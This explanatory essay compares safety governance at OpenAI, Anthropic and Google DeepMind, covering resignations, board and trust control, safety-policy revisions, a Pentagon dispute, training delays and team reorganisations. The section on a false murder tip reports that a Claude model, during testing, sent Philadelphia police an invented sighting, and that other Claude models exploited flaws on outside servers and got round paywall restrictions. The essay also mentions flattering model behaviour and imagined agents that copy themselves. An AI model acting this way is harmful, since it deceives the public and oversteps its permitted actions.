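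In each case OpenAI gave misconduct as the reason, the employee suspected another motive, and the evidence stayed private. These cases do not prove that OpenAI retaliates against critics, since people who raise concerns can also break rules. But an employee deciding whether to object to a launch knows only what has become public, and might reasonably decide to keep quiet. Wang warned former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next". OpenAI could reduce that fear by letting Kolter's committee examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

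### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned for different reasons, which he explained in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had led transparency work on the safety team. 爱范儿 credits him with leading the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseeing the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he argued that the problem was a company that "has thrived by trial and error" and hurried from one launch to the next. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that new rules and laws would not be enough. He wanted AI labs to work more like nuclear power stations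 and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He also called for a new science of controlling dangerous autonomous systems.

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually lets it learn from real use. The GPT-4o episode fits that argument fairly well, since the company noticed the problem over a weekend and could restore the old model. Robinson would reply that this works only while a company can undo its mistakes. His examples were the Hugging Face incident and an imagined future in which autonomous agents behave like ransomware gangs and lock up hospitals' computers. Restoring an old model does not help once an agent has copied itself or its stolen data elsewhere.

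爱范儿 quotes unimpressed commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold. That is a fair question about motive, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct, and Robinson knew the company's safety rules better than almost anyone.

OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. In the weeks before the essay appeared, the company had stopped training its most advanced models and cancelled its latest one because of safety problems found in testing, according to The News International, although another report described the latest model as delayed.

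## Anthropic: a lab founded over a disagreement about safety

Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who had lost confidence in how their employer was handling its technology. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 after leading the work on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy there, left too. They founded Anthropic with five colleagues in early 2021, and all seven were still involved when the company filed to go public in October 2026.

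In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the group that left OpenAI believed that models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, and that anyone building something so powerful had to take great care. He said the group did not think OpenAI's leaders were serious about taking that care. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that Microsoft's investment had not caused the split, and that starting a company with people you trust is more productive than arguing with someone else's vision.

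Keach Hagey's and Karen Hao's 2025 books about OpenAI also describe a struggle for control of the language models and a growing distrust of Sam Altman. This is consistent with the founders' account, because people who think that safety depends on who is in charge will naturally turn a disagreement about safety into one about leadership.

The founders agreed with OpenAI that somebody should build frontier models. They planned to build them carefully and succeed commercially, so that other companies would copy their methods. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the field, which causes much of the criticism the company now gets.

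### Hiring people who share the mission

Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture and speaks to the whole staff every two weeks.

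A shared mission is useful because staff who already care about dangerous capabilities don't need persuading that a worrying test result matters. Founders who have worked together for years can also settle arguments quickly. OpenAI's board and chief executive had stopped trusting each other by 2023, but nothing similar has become public at Anthropic.

The same closeness may also produce conformity. In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for the way a tight-knit group can stop questioning its own assumptions. At Anthropic, the assumption most likely to go unquestioned is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, because someone who rejects it is unlikely to apply for a job there. Staff could argue freely about how to test a model but rarely discuss whether to train it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,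 worries that candidates who know Anthropic looks for cultural fit may praise a safety practice to get the job, and so give other companies a false idea of what attracts researchers.

Amodei said on the podcast that his answer is to try to tell employees plainly what is going wrong. That helps staff trust him but does less to make them contradict him. In its safety policy, Anthropic added a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. In July 2024 the co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, a milder version of OpenAI's problem. He released them from those agreements.

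People who never went through Anthropic's hiring may offer better protection. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access, and he reports that the first have started. They have no career at Anthropic to protect, and they are close enough to see the work, which NASA's independent safety staff often were not.

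### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business now is, and its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of its directors. The Trust is run by a small group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, divides votes among five classes of stock:

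| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | One share with 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
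| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' voting share carries no economic interest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They can therefore keep control while giving away most of their wealth, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent. Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as public shareholders do. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

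If the directors elected by the trust wanted to stop a release and Dario Amodei did not, they could overrule or dismiss him as chief executive, because they would hold a majority on the board. The founders' 50.1 percent would not help him, because it does not count in electing or removing those directors. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

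This partly answers the old question of whether the trust can do anything stockholders dislike. The trust's designers described a safeguard in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that let a supermajority of stockholders act against the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the terms, so outsiders could not tell how much power the trust had. It is now clearer that the founders and staff have a good deal of power over the trust and that outside investors have little.

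Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they also have a formal vote on some matters. The arrangement protects the company's mission from shareholders who want faster profits. It offers much less protection if the founders are wrong, particularly if they have hired people who agree with them.

In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. None of the four is known mainly for AI safety research, whereas the original trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who left in 2024. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership also changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced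 in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined, but Lichtenberg's list of trustees nine months later did not include him.

The trust has chosen directors including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Its directors are not publicly known to have overruled Dario Amodei, the chief executive. His sister Daniela chairs the board, so a director who doubts his judgement has to raise those doubts in meetings that she runs.

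### From test to release

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's safety framework, first published in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The main tests check whether a model can help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automate AI research.

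Before the 2026 revision, a model moved through the policy roughly like this:

1. Staff compared the new model with the last one they had fully tested. A large increase in capability, or six months of further improvements, triggered a full assessment.
2. Testers tried to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, including with its usual refusals removed, and wrote a report on whether it had reached a threshold.
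3. If it had, or if they could not rule it out, other staff had to show that the safeguards for the next level worked. These covered both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. They told the board and the trust about the decision before going ahead.

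The Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy. McCandlish had the job first, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over in 2024. Kaplan understands the models extremely well and has access to any meeting, but he is not independent of the people he checks, because he helps lead the research and owns a large amount of stock. NASA's investigators wanted an authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, whereas Anthropic has given control over releases to two founders in turn, both of them responsible for schedule and cost.

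Anthropic's leaders have sometimes been cautious. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Shortly before, however, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said its policy had not required this, so the company's best-known refusal to release a model rested on its leaders' judgement.

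### February 2026: a resignation and a weaker promise

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organisation under constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He also wrote warmly about his colleagues and his work, and planned to study poetry.

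The letter carries some weight because Sharma knew the safeguards from the inside. But he didn't name any bad decision by Anthropic, so nobody can check his criticism against a particular event. In his November essay, Amodei responded to this kind of criticism in general terms, without mentioning Sharma. He accepted that Anthropic had made many mistakes but said it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

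Two weeks after the resignation, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if it could not provide the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved several of the strictest requirements into the second group.

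Anthropic kept its tests for dangerous capabilities, its existing safeguards and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It now also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models and the protections around them, with outside review in some cases. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although the goals are not binding.

Kaplan defended the change, which *Time* reported in February 2026, by telling the magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic also made the change because its test results often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because it doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements without help from governments. Chris Painter of the testing nonprofit METR told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic going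 into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up. He worried that danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

Both have a point. A rule that forces a careful company to stop while careless ones continue could make things worse. But competitors were the reason for having a rule. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have rivals, and the promise was valuable because it would still apply when stopping became expensive. The company withdrew it as that moment approached. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so the people the policy restrains also write it.

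The risk reports are an improvement on an unexplained decision that a model is safe enough, because outsiders can challenge the reasoning. But they can't replace the old commitment, because a company can describe a risk accurately and still release the model.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was already working with the American armed forces when the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do for surveillance. The government held that elected officials and military law, not a supplier, should settle such questions.

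Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, a deadline that fell three days after the company published the weaker safety policy. Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had used mainly against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

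In court filings that March, Anthropic estimated that the dispute could cost it up to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, however, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

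The company grew despite the consequences of its refusal. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. Nobody could have been sure of that growth in February, so the refusal was still a risk.

Anthropic's structure probably helped here, because the company had no parent to overrule it and no older business that the government could punish. Google, which has its own Pentagon contract, sells the government a much wider range of services. Cohesion helped as well, since the founders could reach a decision quickly and expect their staff to support it. Shared beliefs are useful when the pressure comes from outside and the company is sure of its position, but less so when it needs somebody to question its reasoning, as Anthropic did when it revised its safety policy.

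### A false murder tip

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer. It left the name field blank.

Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", although they barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive.

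The police system treated the message as spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the message in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event. On 9 October the company published an account that included other incidents, in which Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and got round restrictions on data that websites charged for. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and told the Associated Press that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

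OpenAI noticed within a weekend that its GPT-4o update was flattering, partly because hundreds of millions of people were using it. The model in Anthropic's test had no users to complain, so Anthropic depended entirely on its own monitoring, which did not work. Anthropic had also given models live access to other people's websites before it knew it could catch this kind of behaviour.

The episode exposed a gap in the release process. The Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on catastrophic misuse and on models that could escape control, and the main decisions under it are made before a model is trained or released. A clumsy test of a small model already on sale could therefore reach the public without going through any of those decisions. Anthropic behaved better once it had found the problem. It published embarrassing details that nobody else appears to have known, and turned off live internet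 access for all internal evaluations until its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Six weeks' delay, and what it buys

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

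At the same time, the company moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that make models more capable and into work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models while its safeguards caught up. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

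The waiting rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The two-week wait gives people some time to study a new model before it influences its successor. Amodei wants a law making every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the model, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but kept doing research, so its staff will have better methods when training begins.

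The 14-day rule does more, provided that Anthropic keeps following it through the period of fastest progress. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these numbers depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

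Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could set a company back in a close race and still hardly change when the world gets a dangerous model, which is what the forecasters are measuring. Their figure of two or three days also doesn't measure the benefit Amodei mentioned first, since six weeks might be enough to fix a particular hole in the security around the weights. Outsiders would need to know which standard the company failed to meet in November, and whether it meets that standard in January.

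Some people doubted that the pause was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so blatant that an employee would probably expose it. This offers some protection, but only if employees are willing to embarrass a company they believe in. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news, so investors seemed untroubled.

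The delay also complicates the criticism of the February revision, because Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to stop. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not pace itself without the rest of the industry, but to some extent it did pace itself. However, a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. Anthropic's safety practice now depends more on the judgement of its founders, who have often been cautious but cannot promise to remain so.

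### Does a safety lab speed up the race?

Anthropic's existence gave OpenAI another strong competitor. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy starts two races, because other companies may copy its safety practices but also hurry to match its models. He thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low for what it is building. If so, spreading them does little to make up for speeding up the race to build better models.

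Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" here, because being ahead gives a company more influence on the others but also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasises this point because it suggests that Anthropic could have kept part of its influence while pushing less hard.

Anthropic's spending commitments make it harder for the company to hold back. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure. To meet commitments of that size, the company needs a steady supply of better models to sell. Mowshowitz reads the filing as describing a business built around AI that improves AI, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it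 does not achieve this. A month later, Amodei asked for a speed limit on the extreme form of AI that improves AI.

Amodei's main defence is that stopping alone would leave the technology to others, including authoritarian states. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates the argument with hypothetical numbers. If things go well 80 percent of the time when Anthropic gets to very powerful AI first, but 60 percent of the time when a less careful company does, then Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out.

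The argument works only if Anthropic's presence doesn't change those numbers. If competition from Anthropic makes everyone rush, its own chance of success might fall from 80 percent to 65, and the careless company's from 60 to 45. Anthropic would still be right to stay in a race that had already become this dangerous, but joining would have left the world better off only if Anthropic was fairly likely to win. If it had a one-in-four chance of winning, the average chance of success would be 50 percent, worse than the 60 percent the careless company would have had by itself. Nobody knows the real figures, and OpenAI and Google would have competed without Anthropic.

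Lifland's group objects to the defence on different grounds. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If talks fail, it favours slow development instead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

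Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the head of the company currently leading the AI race should not decide how fast everyone develops the technology. He is less interested in whether Amodei is sincere. Amodei partly concedes Karpf's objection by proposing that governments test models and be able to block dangerous ones. Until a law provides for this, the decision to slow Anthropic down belongs mainly to Amodei and his six co-founders.

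## Google DeepMind: an acquired lab drawn into its parent

DeepMind's founders once wanted the sort of legal control over their lab that Anthropic's founders have over theirs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010, intending to build artificial general intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, thought this would take about 20 years.

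DeepMind had a 20-year plan and nothing to sell, so it needed a funder willing to wait for returns. Google bought it in January 2014 for around £400 million, according to press reports. At the founders' request, Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to create an ethics board to oversee how it used the lab's AI. DeepMind stayed in London and kept choosing its own research.

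### The ethics board and the failed bid for independence

According to later accounts, the ethics board met only once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Google never published the board's membership. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale and was one of the people invited to supervise the lab. A few months after the meeting, he helped found OpenAI, a competitor.

DeepMind's leaders then tried to secure their independence legally. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent company, Alphabet, and they hoped DeepMind could become a largely separate business within Alphabet. Parmy Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* describes one version of the plan, a "global interest company" that would have worked partly like a nonprofit. The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that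 Google had ended the talks about DeepMind's independence after several years.

Google had a reasonable case for keeping control of DeepMind. It had paid for the lab through years of losses, and in 2019 the parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Few shareholders would want to give up control of a company after spending that much on it. Oversight went instead to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, whose members were mostly senior Google executives, so the people judging the ethics of DeepMind's work also wanted to use it.

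In an earlier, smaller case, DeepMind lost a safeguard when Google took over its health team. In 2016 DeepMind had appointed a panel of outsiders to review its health work, which used British hospital records, and let them publish their findings. Google announced in 2018 that it was absorbing the team, and the panel ended.

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to overrule the business, but they could not make their decision last. DeepMind's founders had an agreement whose terms Google never published, and a staff of scientists Google did not want to lose. Their influence depended on Google valuing DeepMind's goodwill more than closer control of its work. That was easier for Google while DeepMind's work had little to do with Google's income.

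### Two labs with different habits

Google already had an AI lab, Google Brain, when it bought DeepMind. The engineer Jeff Dean and others had started Brain in 2011 at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Brain gave researchers a lot of freedom to pick their own problems and had close ties to Google's products. Its work improved speech recognition and translation, and in 2017 its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

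DeepMind's leaders preferred large teams with a fixed target, often a game or a scientific problem where success was easy to judge. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper later received a share of a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

By 2022 neither lab's way of working was well suited to releasing products. Brain had excellent language models but no agreed plan for turning them into a product, and DeepMind was used to working at a distance from teams that had customers. The labs were also competing for computing power to train similar models.

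In April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google announced that it was merging DeepMind and Google Brain. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that "one focused team" with Google's computing resources would speed up progress (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, Google DeepMind, and Dean moved out of management to become chief scientist. Google also presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

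The merger gave Hassabis more power inside Google but made his lab less independent of it. In the terms of the research on acquisitions, Google had chosen coordination over autonomy. Search, the cloud business and Google's chatbot now all needed Gemini, the family of models the combined unit was building. Pichai later moved the team behind the Gemini app under Hassabis to improve "feedback loops" between models and users, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*.

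Researchers still worked on two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* describes similar frustration in 2024, citing *Bloomberg Businessweek*'s interviews with about two dozen employees. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had started holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to avoid helping competitors. Such delays are a normal precaution for a technology company, but many of DeepMind's scientists had joined a lab that published its best work.

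### August 2026: Hassabis steps back and nobody replaces him as chief executive

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would continue to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the unit as senior vice president rather than chief executive, reporting to Pichai. He became responsible for Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

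Dean left at the same time to start a company, Discovery Loop, with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, an engineer, and Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, both researchers. Google is investing in it. A spokesperson said the two changes were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

Hassabis explained the change to staff by saying that he thought artificial general intelligence was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Several accounts suggest that he had already stepped back from managing. The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu was running DeepMind from day to day. Five people told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had passed responsibility for Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023 (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led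 to its big AI reshuffle*). Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, also thought that the announcement only formalised an existing arrangement (赵, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, citing Bloomberg).

Many staff still saw the change as a loss. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), described power moving from London to Mountain View and the lab being partly absorbed into the rest of Google. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Others pointed out that Hassabis had been a chief executive, whereas Kavukcuoglu was one of Google's many senior vice presidents.

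Google disputed this account. Its spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View. According to two people who spoke to Cai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at a staff meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the transfer.

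Conflict among senior leaders may also explain Hassabis's move. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (2026) reports that people close to DeepMind suspect a falling-out at the top, but calls this informed speculation. 鲍, in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Google executives had grown frustrated with Hassabis's lack of attention to commercial needs. One complaint was that he had made AlphaFold free, so it earned almost nothing. A person close to Google denied any tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the original launch of Gemini.

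Hassabis could delegate Gemini to a deputy and still be the person who argued with Pichai about what DeepMind would refuse to do, so knowing who ran daily work doesn't settle whether DeepMind lost independence. Because he had founded the lab and won a Nobel Prize, overruling him in public would have embarrassed Google. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years and may share all of Hassabis's views, but since 2025 he has also been Google's chief AI architect, responsible for putting Gemini into the company's products. He would find it harder to object to a launch that he had promised to other departments. As chair, Hassabis advises the unit's leaders, and Google has not said that he can stop a release.

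The new arrangement has advantages. There is one fewer manager between Gemini's developers and Pichai, so a warning about a model could reach him sooner. One of Cai's sources said that senior people in Google's cloud division expect less conflict with DeepMind over the company's limited supply of AI chips.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has influence but no executive title. He and Larry Page together hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes. One of Cai's sources said Brin had used his implicit power to direct resources towards recursive self-improvement. Brin said in June that he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, and admitted that this was sometimes disruptive. Google's safety staff may therefore need to persuade Brin, whom no formal review process covers.

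### Where the responsibility staff went

Google has reorganised several groups with similar names, and writers often confuse them when describing the changes. The Responsible AI team studied problems such as bias and developed ways to reduce them. A separate team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed the company's projects against its published AI principles. In 2026 an AI responsibility team inside DeepMind tested models and studied their effects on people.

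| Date | Team | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible AI researchers | Separate teams | One group in Google Research |
| Early 2024 | Most of Responsible Innovation | The compliance office, in global affairs | Trust and safety, also in global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI researchers | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | About 90 AI responsibility staff | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

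The 2021 change followed a dispute over Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. In December 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. She says the company then dismissed her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes how Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. This gave the teams a senior representative, but they still worked for the research organisation whose technology they criticised.

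The Responsible Innovation team was further from the researchers. It reviewed other people's projects from within global affairs, the division that also handles lobbying and public policy. In early 2024 its founder, Jen Gennai, left the team, and Google moved 90 percent of it to trust and safety, which deals with abuse of the company's products. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that this made employees doubt whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. The reviewers stayed in the same division, so the move did not change how independent they were of model development. They now worked with colleagues who saw how people misused products after launch, but no longer belonged to a team whose only job was to question projects.

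In April 2024 Pichai moved the Responsible AI researchers from Google Research into DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", as he wrote in *Building for our AI future*. He also moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety, standardised the requirements for launching AI features and promised more testing.

Two months before this move, Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images, as Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* recounts. Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing. The incident strengthened the case for the move, since researchers who worked beside the model's developers would have a better chance of catching such a fault early. But the researchers gave up some independence, because their managers now answered to the executive responsible for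 delivering Gemini.

In late August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. These staff had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users' psychology, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report. Some of them may have been among the researchers who joined DeepMind in 2024, but the two groups were not identical.

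Team members told colleagues that the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work and so to know less about which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

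The 90 people formally gained independence, because they no longer work for the executive who has to deliver Gemini. But they now work under global affairs, whose staff have to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe, and a worrying test result makes that harder. Google may have done nearly the reverse of what NASA's critics recommended, by taking testers away from the engineers and putting them under people who have their own reason to prefer good results.

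The best argument against the 2026 transfer is Pichai's own from 2024, that safety work improves when people sit close to the models. If that is right, Google needs to explain why these 90 people should sit further away. Google justified the transfer as a way to bring responsibility teams closer to each other. That could work if the testers keep their access to unreleased models and can report bad results directly to whoever approves the launch. The refused transfers are a bad sign, since specialists who didn't want to move may look for jobs elsewhere.

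### The safety researchers and councils that remain

DeepMind's technical safety researchers are a different group. The AGI Safety and Alignment team works on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, understanding what happens inside models, and testing for dangerous abilities. Legg has supported this work since DeepMind's early years. The team's chain of managers leads to Kavukcuoglu, which gives it both the closeness to model development that the 90 people feared losing and the weakness that comes with it.

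DeepMind first published Google's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Staff test models against a lower alert threshold so that they have warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches that level, they must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body must then approve the case before general release.

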